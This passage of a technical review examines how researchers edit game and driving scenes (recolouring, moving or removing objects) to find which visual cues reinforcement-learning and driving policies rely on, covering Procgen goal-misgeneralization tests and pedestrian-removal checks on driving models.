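The agent with ordinary frames lost almost three quarters of its score when the player looked different, but almost nothing when the enemy pigs did. It therefore seems to rely on the player's usual appearance to locate the player. The result for the pigs is harder to interpret, because the agent might recognise them however the game draws them, or it might make little use of them. Moving or removing the pigs could distinguish these explanations.

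With identical blocks, neither edit did any harm, because the blocks replaced the new drawings before the network received them. The agent that received the objects' own pixels lost about a third of its score in each edited game, because those pixels included the new drawings. The 80 per cent loss in the fifth row shows that an object-centred design can also make an agent more fragile. The extractor may treat pigs as a new type of object, which would leave the usual enemy picture empty. A change that looks cosmetic to a person would then remove the enemies from the agent's input.

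*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares descriptions that give objects' absolute positions with ones that give their positions relative to each other. It trains agents on 13 games, with five seeds each, then tests them on HackAtari edits. An agent that receives only relative positions can't react when the whole scene shifts sideways, so the input would again explain its steadiness under that edit.

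Object-centred input gives no such protection when an edit changes how the game works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* reports that its masked agents remain vulnerable to these changes. The concept-bottleneck agents had the same weakness in Pong, where they learned to follow the wrong object even though they received a clean list of objects.

### Unfamiliar scenes and lost cues

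An obvious objection to most of these results is that almost any edit to an Atari game takes the agent off-distribution. If an agent scores less when the cars turn black, the change may have disturbed the network's internal signals enough to spoil its play, even if the agent was not using the cars' colour.

Researchers who run these tests can reply that many of the edited games are easier than the originals, and that people cope with them. The 2024 table supports this. On seven of the nine edits, agents trained on the edited game scored at least 90 per cent of what the original agents scored in the ordinary game, and on four they scored more. The edited games are therefore playable from the same greyscale images and with the same kind of network. Anyone who claims that an agent has learned to cross roads or find its way around a maze has to explain why it can't do so when the task gets simpler.

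This reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the edited games are too hard, but not to the objection about cues. Human success shows that the edited scene makes sense to people, who have seen stationary cars and unfamiliar mazes before. People can also adjust as they play, while the agent's weights are fixed during the test. Retrained agents have had millions of frames to get used to the new scene. Neither comparison shows whether the original agent failed because it lost a cue it needed or because it had never seen such an image.

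The large drops across many games are good evidence that these agents learned something narrower than the skill their scores suggested, but weak evidence about which feature any one agent uses. To identify that feature, researchers need an edit that changes only one relation in the scene and for which the possible explanations predict different behaviour.

LazyEnemy comes close to meeting both conditions. The objection still applies, since a correlation of 0.996 means that agents rarely saw the opponent's paddle far from the ball's height in training. Any test that separates two cues that always occurred together has to create a combination the agent hasn't seen. But the claim is about exactly that combination, and the objects themselves are all familiar. Results from the decision tree, the agents trained without the opponent and the agents rewarded for following the ball all support the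 same conclusion.

The published results for the image-based agents are scores, which don't record where the agent moved its paddle. A more direct test would freeze the opponent at several different heights while the ball follows the same path. If the agent's paddle ends up higher when the frozen paddle is higher, the agent is following it, because confusion alone wouldn't be expected to shift the agent's misses in that direction.

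For colour edits, a null edit can serve as a similar control. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, and separately recoloured the score display together with the wall above the bricks, so that both edits changed a similar number of pixels. They tested both edits on ten agents for each of four algorithms, at every million steps of training. The Freeway result, a drop of 6.8 crossings when the cars turned black, has no such control, so we can't tell how much the agents would have lost if the pavement had turned black instead.

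## Procgen tests that set colour, shape and position against each other

Procgen generates a new layout for every level, so moving or redrawing the goal departs less from an agent's training than most Atari edits do. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen for cue-conflict tests. They trained their agents with PPO and the IMPALA network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agents had no memory and received one colour frame at a time.

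In their Maze test, the agent is a mouse that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The test mazes had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the mouse could follow either the colour or the shape of its old goal. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, 95 per cent interval about 82 to 94 per cent), excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

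A later experiment with many more agents suggests a different explanation for this apparent preference for colour over shape. The line was also often missing from the agent's shrunken picture. The tests of position are easier to interpret.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

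The agents were therefore not following the coin's appearance, but they could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. The test with the permeable end wall separates these two possibilities. The policy took the agent through the wall every time, which fits "move right", while the value estimate peaked just before the wall.

The training setup probably explains the mismatch. Touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to stop at the wall and could always move right without losing reward. The value estimate had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the wall was a good sign that the reward was close.

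When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed the moved coin much less often, and randomising more levels reduced the misses further. In the randomised levels, an agent that ran past the coin got no reward, so following the coin brought more reward than moving right.

Smaller variations in position had less effect. In another version of Maze, the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner during training. Agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. When the region is small, going to the corner still brings the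 agent close to the cheese, so it loses little when the cheese isn't exactly there.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of this test with mazes of a fixed size, and two ways its edits can go wrong. Cheese placed at random sometimes lands in the corner again, where both cues lead to the same place. Adding a wall or moving the mouse can cut off the route to the cheese. An experimenter should therefore check each edited maze before counting the result.

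Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which the agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

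It also occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Like the parked red car in the road game, these keys look like the real object but don't play its role. An agent that tracked the identity of keys would not have tried to reach them.

### How often an agent touches what it ignores

An agent that ignores a coin will still pick it up if the coin lies on its route. To interpret a pick-up rate, the experimenter therefore needs to know how often an agent would reach the coin without information about where it is. The invisible-object baseline measures this by keeping the coin in the game state, hiding it from the agent's picture, and counting how often the agent passes through the coin's position.

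By this measure, Langosco and colleagues' standard agent missed the moved coin slightly less often than an agent that could not detect it. Saying that the agent ignored the coin therefore slightly overstates the result, though the coin had at most a small influence on where the agent went.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, where the baseline matters even more. They trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a player that could not see the coin got it in 55.50 per cent, which leaves only 3.63 percentage points to explain.

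With so many levels, chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. But the coin-blind player was a short script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It had not learned to avoid monsters or lava, and a player that dies early misses every coin further on. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's better survival could account for the whole gap. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

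A fairer comparison would use the same trained agent with the coin made invisible, because the two players would be equally skilled. The scores in this replication also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues gave another agent extra training on an estimated reward for reaching the coin, without telling it the true reward in the new levels. That agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, so the levels did not limit agents to the standard agent's low score.

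In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) recommends a related baseline for whole-game scores, the return of a player that presses buttons at random on the same levels. On unseen levels of ordinary CoinRun, random play scored 3.28 out of 10 and PPO agents trained for only 8 million steps scored 5.72. In Heist, a game of collecting keys to open locks, similar agents scored 2.88 and random play scored 3.15. Editing scenes would reveal little about which cues those Heist agents rely on, because their scores gave no sign that they could play unseen levels.

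Keshari also found that scores can depend heavily on how actions are chosen. An experimenter can sample from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. In CoinRun the figures were 5.72 and 3.57. An experimenter who used one rule on the original scene and the other on the edited scene could therefore mistake the difference for a large effect of the edit.

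### Invisible buzzsaws

The invisible-object method can also show that an agent does respond to something. In another CoinRun experiment, researchers made the buzzsaws invisible. Buzzsaws are fixed obstacles that kill the player on contact, and the invisible ones were just as deadly. The agent had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version.

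The researchers also tried to produce the same blindness by changing the network instead of the picture. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they had found a pattern of activity that tended to appear wherever there was a buzzsaw. If **a** is the layer's activity at some place in the image and **v** is the buzzsaw pattern, the edited network passes on

**a** − [(**a** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)] **v**

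to the next layer. This removes the part of the activity that matches the pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. They played 10,000 levels with each version and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Network blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
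| Buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

An agent with no information about the buzzsaws hits them in about a third of levels. The ordinary agent did so in fewer than four in a thousand, so it relied on their appearance to avoid them. This result is much stronger than the one for the coin, because hiding the coin would have changed the number of pick-ups only slightly.

This test also has fewer confounds than most. A level with invisible buzzsaws looks like an ordinary level with fewer obstacles, so the image stays close to the training distribution. The agent's other failures did not increase, which is evidence against a general loss of skill.

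The network edit was just as selective but had a smaller effect. It raised buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, about 39 per cent of the 31.83-point increase seen when the buzzsaws were invisible. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about 50 per cent, but the researchers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities.

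A feature inside a network can therefore be part of how the agent detects an object without being all of it. The network edit alone could have shown that the pattern mattered, but not how much the agent relied on buzzsaws overall. Making the buzzsaws invisible shows that the agent needs to detect them, but it removes their colour, outline and position together, so it doesn't show how the agent detects them. The next step would be to recolour the buzzsaws or draw them as round objects without teeth.

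### Colour preference or a single colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek returned to the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. They trained more than 1,000 PPO agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Their small mazes and redrawn objects kept both goals visible and cut the time for one training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

In the main experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their training seed learned to reach a yellow line. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played the same 1,000 unseen mazes, where touching either object ended the episode. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached and how many steps it took. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps and a random agent 96, so the number of steps showed whether an agent could still find its way to a goal.

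They also measured an invisible-object baseline. When the maze contained a yellow line and an invisible object, the agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, simply because it was in the way. An agent that always aims for the gem will therefore reach it first in only about 80 per cent of mazes. If *p* is the share of mazes in which an agent reaches the gem first, and it always aims for one object or the other, then the share in which it was aiming for the gem is roughly

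(*p* − 0.2) / 0.6.

An agent that reached the gem first in 65 per cent of mazes would have been aiming for it in about 75 per cent. A score well above 80 per cent means the agent was avoiding the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed this in some agents trained on a red line. These agents may have treated blue and green lines as walls.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and still played well, as in the original experiment. Several played just as well but had no preference. When the researchers changed the line from red to green, many agents now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object.

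A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this. Neither red nor green is yellow, so an agent looking for something yellow should have chosen the gem both times.

This result comes from how the agent receives colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for high values in either the red or the green grid alone, and both methods earn the same reward in training. A blue line is the hardest case because its values are the opposite of yellow's in all three grids.

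To make the effect easier to isolate, the researchers trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds in place of the textured ones. A red line on black appears only in the red grid, and a green line only in the green grid. The yellow gem appears in both. This gives the following predictions for two simple kinds of agent that also respond to shape:

| Grid the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
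|---|---|---|
| Red | both visible; takes the line for its shape | only the gem visible; takes the gem |
| Green | only the gem visible; takes the gem | both visible; takes the line for its shape |

The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other, although it finds its goal the same way in both.

The results broadly fit. The tests with the red and green lines gave much more similar results on black backgrounds than on textured ones. The textures probably caused the earlier difference, because their colours are not spread evenly over the three grids. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids.

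Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether the two choices were related. If an agent that prefers the green line to the red one mainly uses the green grid, it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since the red line is invisible in that grid. A regression across the 100 agents found this relationship, with an agent's choice between the two lines accounting for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem (R² = 0.56).

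That supports the explanation well but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as colour. A result from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background is harder to explain. Only the red grid contains the goal in that setting, so the researchers expected no ambiguity about which grid to use. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each.

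In the red grid, a yellow line is identical to the red line from training, so an agent that used only that grid and recognised the shape would have chosen the yellow line. The agents that chose the gem may have been avoiding the green in the yellow line, but nobody has tested this.

These agents mostly found the goal through one or two colour grids, and shape could matter when both objects appeared in those grids, so "prefers colour" described them poorly. This conclusion applies to the simplified maze, where Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced the original result. They acknowledge that agents trained in more varied surroundings might develop a real preference for colour or shape.

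### Why one agent is not enough

Which grid an agent came to use depended on the training seed. With the green line, someone who had trained only one agent could have correctly reported that it preferred shape or that it preferred colour, depending on the seed. Testing that agent in more mazes would not have revealed the other preference.

This is an example of underspecification, because the reward did not distinguish between the possible rules. The same problem affected the comparison of shape and colour in *KAGE-Bench*, where the differences between seeds were larger than the effects of the edits.

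To find out how unusual an agent could be, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers.

One of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing well. Another did worse than random play when each line appeared in only one grid, though it did well with purple lines. Two agents had no preference between the original white line and a yellow one, as if they did not use the blue grid. With 1,000 mazes per test, chance can't explain the strong preferences. However, a search through thousands of results will always find something odd, and the researchers attributed one agent's slightly inconsistent choices to chance.

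If one training run in ten produces an agent that follows a different cue from the rest, a researcher has to train 29 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. If it is one run in 512, the researcher has to train about 1,500. Studies with three or five seeds can therefore detect what most agents do, but they will usually miss a minority.

Even an average over many agents can hide strong individual preferences. In the test with red and green lines, the average was close to no preference, although some agents strongly favoured one or the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek published a point for every agent, which makes such splits visible. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the training levels, because the seed controlled both.

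### Agents that follow shape

Brown and Young found the opposite in their mazes, where shape generally influenced an agent's choice more than colour did. Their PPO agents had an older type of network, with three convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and received pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Each square of the maze covered 16 by 16 pixels, so the differences between a cross, a ring and a diamond were easy to represent, and red, green and blue each occupied a single grid of values.

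For every pair of objects, the researchers ran 100 mazes and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first. Crosses had the most influence and the colour black had the least. The walls were black too, which may have made black a poor signal for a goal.

Earlier training also affected agents' choices. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept favouring features of the first goal even when the second lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to rely on it more, and the second goal's new shape gained less influence than it otherwise would have. Two agents trained on the same two goals could therefore make different choices because they met the goals in a different order.

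Each combination of goals had only one training seed, though the large number of similar combinations partly makes up for this. The tendency to follow shape is an average over many agents, so it is better supported than a result from one agent. It does not contradict the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, because the network, image size, colours and shapes all differed, and no experiment has changed these one at a time. Whether agents prefer colour or shape seems to depend on how visible each cue is and how the image encodes it.

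### Goal and texture swaps in 3D worlds

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) made similar edits in three-dimensional worlds. They trained agents to find a bed, a fridge or a television in five simulated houses, with five seeds per house. A PPO agent that learned directly from images succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes. Its success rate fell to 58 per cent when they replaced only the goal object with another of the same type, and to 59 per cent when they instead repainted the walls, floors and ceilings.

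New lighting serves as a control for the goal swap. It shifted the picture's colours by about five grey levels out of 255, compared with about one for the new goal object, but left the agent's success almost unchanged. The amount of change in the picture therefore can't explain why the agent failed after the goal swap; it had come to rely on one particular bed or fridge.

The swap still doesn't show whether the agent relied on the object's colour or its shape, since the replacement differed in both. The repainting is harder to interpret. The goal stayed in the same place throughout training in each house, so an agent could have learned the route and used the walls and floors as landmarks. The effect also varied between houses. Averaged over the study's eight kinds of agent, repainting lowered success from 96 to 87 per cent in one house and from 90 to 32 per cent in another. Each house had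 only one new set of surfaces.

Pretraining also affected the results. Another PPO agent received its images through DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. It succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes after the goal swap and in 72 per cent after the repainting.

Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, tested how new wall textures affected agents in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The new textures lowered a PPO agent's average score by 11 per cent. A second PPO agent also received a label for each pixel, such as wall, player or medical kit. Its score fell by 1 per cent when the labels were perfect and by 5 per cent when another network predicted them. Changing the walls' textures should not have changed their labels, so this agent had a cue that the edit did not affect. Huang treated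 the test as a side experiment and compared only the best agent of each kind, so some of the difference could come from the training seeds.

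## Driving tests that remove road users or change the lighting

Driving tests can be closed-loop or open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the policy's steering and braking move the car, so an edit can have consequences many seconds later. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a scene and outputs a decision or a planned path for the next few seconds, and the experimenter compares these outputs without letting the car drive on. Most of the policies tested by removing road users learned from demonstrations, some with a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent learns from reward alone.

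### Drivers trained by reinforcement learning

The closest driving counterpart to the Procgen colour tests uses CarRacing, a simple game in which the agent earns reward for each piece of track it visits. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) reports closed-loop tests of a pixel-based PPO agent. At the start of each episode, the experimenters lightened or darkened the road and the grass by separate random amounts, each up to a fifth of the full range. The agent's average score over 100 episodes fell from 865 to 505.

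The standard deviation rose from 159 to 464, so the agent probably didn't drive slightly worse in every run. A mix of about six ordinary runs to four that scored near zero would give a similar average and spread. Adding a red blob to the background hardly affected the score (855), so unfamiliar objects don't always disrupt this agent. But the colour edit changed the road, the grass and the contrast between them at once, and the agent could have relied on any of these.

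The same experimenters also built an agent that steers using only the positions of ten small image patches it selects. An evolutionary algorithm tuned it using episode scores. With the new colours, its score fell only slightly, from 914 to 866. But when the experimenters drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove there. It was following something that looked like a lane, whether or not driving there earned reward.

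Training on many colours can fail as a remedy. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, PPO agents failed to learn CarRacing when they trained with part of the background recoloured across the full range of colours.

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes painting black lines on the road in front of the imitation and reinforcement-learning drivers that came with the CARLA simulator. Both drove in closed loop using camera images. In some runs, the lines sent them into the opposite lane or off the road, and the reinforcement-learning driver was affected more.

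The experimenters searched for line positions and angles that disrupted driving, so the test shows that marks a human driver would ignore can redirect these cars. It doesn't measure how much either agent relies on road markings in ordinary traffic. We also can't attribute the difference between the agents to whether they learned from rewards or demonstrations because, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, only the imitation-learning agent trained with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of its images).

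Object removal is just as rare for such agents. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives a few single-frame examples from Enduro, an Atari racing game. In one, the agent steered left as a blue car approached. When the experimenters erased the car, the agent still steered left but also accelerated. In that frame, the car seems to have kept the agent from accelerating, but not to have made it steer left.

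There appear to be no controlled tests that recolour or re-texture vehicles for a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggested testing how self-driving models perceive red, yellow and green, but the driver that brakes for anything red is still hypothetical. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reinforcement-learning driver hit pedestrians less often than their other drivers did, which they tentatively attribute to the large penalty for hitting them. Without editing the scene, for example by removing the pedestrians, we can't tell whether the driver was responding to them.

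### Removing objects to explain a stop

Researchers first removed objects from driving scenes to explain individual decisions. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) mentions an early example in which the developers of ChauffeurNet, a driving model trained by imitation, deleted objects from its input to see whether its predictions changed.

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, developed a systematic version for recorded video. Their network learned from human driving, by supervised learning, to label a clip of about one second as "Go" or "Stop". It received camera frames along with features of each detected object, and the test was open-loop. Whenever the human driver had stopped, they did the following:

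1. Detect every vehicle and pedestrian and track it through the clip.
2. Mask one of them in every frame and delete its features.
3. Run the network again and record its confidence in "Go".
4. Repeat for each object, and pick the one whose removal made "Go" most likely.

The researchers compared the chosen object with the one that human annotators had marked as the reason for stopping. Average accuracy was 81 per cent in congestion, 43 per cent for crossing vehicles and 27 per cent for crossing pedestrians, whereas choosing at random would have scored 6, 15 and 7 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the annotators, not whether the test found what the network relied on. If the network had stopped because of a different object, a perfect removal test would have identified that object and been marked incorrect.

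During training, Li and colleagues also masked random objects in the "Go" clips and kept the label, which made the network more familiar with gaps in the picture. They couldn't do the same for the "Stop" clips because they didn't know what the human driver would have done if an object had been missing. A driver queuing at a red light, for example, would still have stopped without the car in front.

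### When either of two objects is enough

The problem with the queue at the red light applies to removal tests in general. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, illustrate it with a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. Either approaching car is enough to make it wait, so if an experimenter removes one, it still waits for the other. Removing one object at a time therefore makes both seem irrelevant.

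In the next table, A and B are the approaching cars, and 1 means the agent's car waits while 0 means it goes. The table also includes a contrasting case in which the agent's car stops only if both objects are present. For example, A could be a parked van that narrows the road and B an oncoming car, when the agent's car could pass either one alone.

| Objects present | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
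|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are three common ways to score an object:

- **Remove one** compares the full scene with the scene minus that object. At the T-junction, A scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does B.
- **Add one** compares an empty scene with a scene containing only that object. A scores 1 − 0 = 1, and so does B.
- **Average over all orders**, also known as the Shapley value, adds the objects one by one in every possible order and averages the change each makes on arrival. If A arrives first, A scores 1 and B scores 0. If B arrives first, the scores are reversed, so each averages 0.5.

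| Method | Either is enough: A, B | Both are needed: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Add one | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average over all orders | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Removing one object at a time misses an object when another would have the same effect, and adding one at a time misses objects that matter only in combination, such as the van and the oncoming car. Averaging gives every contributing object some credit, but it scores both kinds of object the same, so the scores don't show whether one object would have been enough. The scores also shrink as a group grows. If each of five pedestrians would stop the car alone, each scores only 0.2.

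With two suspected objects, the simplest solution is to run all four combinations and report them. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, so experimenters with many objects have to choose a few groups or sample some of the orders.

Lusvarghi and colleagues added one object at a time. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, rather than a policy trained from images. They gave it a list of objects and examined only its planned path. An empty road is easy to create in such a list. For a policy that drives from camera images, an experimenter would have to erase every road user from the picture, which leaves many painted patches.

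The choice of method also affects how objects are classified. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls an object "active" if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. By that definition, neither car at the T-junction is active.

The way a pedestrian is removed from a scene can affect the result. When Li and colleagues masked individual pedestrians in a group, the network's confidence in "Go" rose each time, although the remaining pedestrians should have been enough to stop the car. They suspected that the mask also weakened the network's signals from the neighbouring pedestrians, which would make it a fat-hand edit. The effect was smaller, as they had expected, when they painted background over each pedestrian instead.

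### The Check-Up: six drivers, with and without a pedestrian

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough removal test, the Check-Up, on six released driving policies. All six used camera images, and one also used LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Three learned by imitation, and the published training methods of the other three add a stage of reinforcement learning. The test was open-loop, and its main comparison used 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path.

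1. **Find the pedestrian.** They projected the pedestrian's recorded three-dimensional position into the front camera's image and traced the outline with a segmentation network.
2. **Remove the pedestrian.** An inpainting network filled the outlined area, plus a margin of nine pixels. For the policy with LiDAR, they also deleted the laser points on the pedestrian.
3. **Make the null edit.** From the same original image, they made a night-style version that was darker, bluer, less colourful and noisier. Before the tint and noise, a mid-grey pixel falls from 128 to about 25 on the 255-point scale.
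4. **Check both edits.** An independent object detector found the pedestrian in 100 per cent of the originals, 8.5 per cent of the removals and 89.9 per cent of the night-style images.
5. **Compare the plans.** Each policy planned a path for the original and for each edited image, and the researchers measured how far apart the paths were.

In the detector check, a network other than the one under test usually failed to detect the removed road users. The night-style edit also hid about a tenth of the pedestrians from this detector, so the edit was not entirely irrelevant to the driving task.

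The distance between two plans X and Y is the average gap between the car's planned positions at the same moments, taken every tenth of a second from 0 to 2.5 seconds:

D(X, Y) = (1/26) × Σₜ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

The Check-Up uses two such distances:

- *F* = D(original, pedestrian removed)
- *I* = D(original, night-style)

If a policy responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting, removing a pedestrian should move its plan much farther (*F*) than changing the lighting does (*I*). For all six policies, the average *F* was smaller than the average *I*. In a second set of recorded frames, from Boston and Singapore, removing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the lighting did.

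That comparison is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a null edit should be similar in size to the real edit, and the night-style edit changes almost every pixel while the removal changes one patch. A better control for the removal pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. This produced only 5 to 17 per cent of the removal effect, so most of that effect came from the missing pedestrian.

The lighting result is still worrying, because three of the policies planned to drive 12, 16 and 37 per cent faster in the darker images and to pass closer to the pedestrian.

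### Why a moved plan is not yet a safe response

*F* measures how far a plan moves, but not in which direction. Suppose a policy plans to drive at 5 metres per second without the pedestrian and 4 with the pedestrian in view. The two plans separate by a metre every second, so *F* is 1.25 metres. *F* would be the same if the policy sped up from 4 to 5 on seeing the pedestrian. A swerve towards someone can likewise produce the same *F* as a swerve away.

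Yang and colleagues therefore counted a response as genuine avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the average clearance by at least half a metre. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, they also required *F* to exceed *I*. Of the 1,476 combinations of scene and policy, 35 met all three conditions.

Most of these recordings came from a stationary car, for which the right response is often to stay put. So the researchers reran each scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. They kept only the cases that needed a response, where the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9 per cent) showed genuine avoidance. This count did not require *F* to exceed *I*, because there were no night-style plans at the added speeds.

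Each policy's median change in clearance in these cases was between 0.00 and 0.03 metres, so the half-metre thresholds don't explain the low figure. The policies planned to drive forward once the pedestrian was removed, so, unlike at the T-junction, no other object was holding the car back.

In many scenes, the added speeds don't match the earlier frames that some of the policies also receive, because those frames show a car standing still. But at the recorded speeds alone, there was one avoidance in 53 cases, also 1.9 per cent.

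The next table shows how often the plans would have hit the pedestrian in the second set of frames at 8 metres per second. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with a path planner.

| Policy | Reinforcement-learning stage | Planned distance relative to the human's | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
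| DiffusionDrive | no | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | no | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | yes | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | no | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | yes | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | yes | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to any policy's collision rate. DiffusionDrive rarely hit anyone, largely because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. If the test had measured collisions without removing the pedestrian, DiffusionDrive's low collision rate would have looked like caution towards pedestrians.

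Collision rates showed no clear link to whether a policy had a reinforcement-learning stage. DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA both had one, but DiffusionDriveV2 had the lowest collision rate and AutoVLA the second highest. The policies also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. SimLingo's result should be interpreted cautiously too, because the policy was trained entirely in the CARLA simulator, without real camera images.

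### What recorded frames leave out

In an open-loop test on recorded driving, the car returns to its recorded position before each new frame. A plan to slow down therefore doesn't reduce the car's speed in the next frame, and a policy that would have braked a second later can't do so. The 1.9 per cent is the share of plans that changed in time to be counted, not an estimate of how often these cars would avoid a pedestrian on the road.

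The pedestrian's movements are fixed too. In the recording, the pedestrian was walking near a car driven by a human, and might have hurried or stepped back if the car had behaved differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome per episode. Its benchmark uses CARLA to run the same scene several times, for example with and without a vehicle emerging from a side street. The benchmark's cars follow fixed scripts, but experimenters could test a policy in closed loop the same way.

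Recorded frames can still give repeatable comparisons between policies. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on frames from Boston, then tested them on frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four held, including the order of the policies by planned distance and the prediction that changing the lighting would shift every plan more than removing the pedestrian would. Only 60 per cent of the exact values stayed within the intervals estimated from the Boston frames.

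### Removing objects for vision-language driving models

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 recorded street scenes. They tested Alpamayo 1, which learned from demonstrations and is an earlier relative of Alpamayo-1.5. The test was open-loop, and the model received a single front-camera image, with its other cameras blanked out. Because the model samples several paths at random, they compared the average path before and after each removal.

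Traffic lights affected the plans more than their small size would suggest. Removing a red light moved the planned path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the red and green lights were in different scenes and a car at a red light is usually stationary. Changing a light from red to green in the same image would test colour directly.

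The results for individual objects were unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the same network three times with different random numbers for sampling its paths, and only about 6 per cent of objects kept the same rank in their scene. Of the objects in the top three, 40 per cent stayed there. That is more than chance would produce, but too little to support a claim about one object in one scene.

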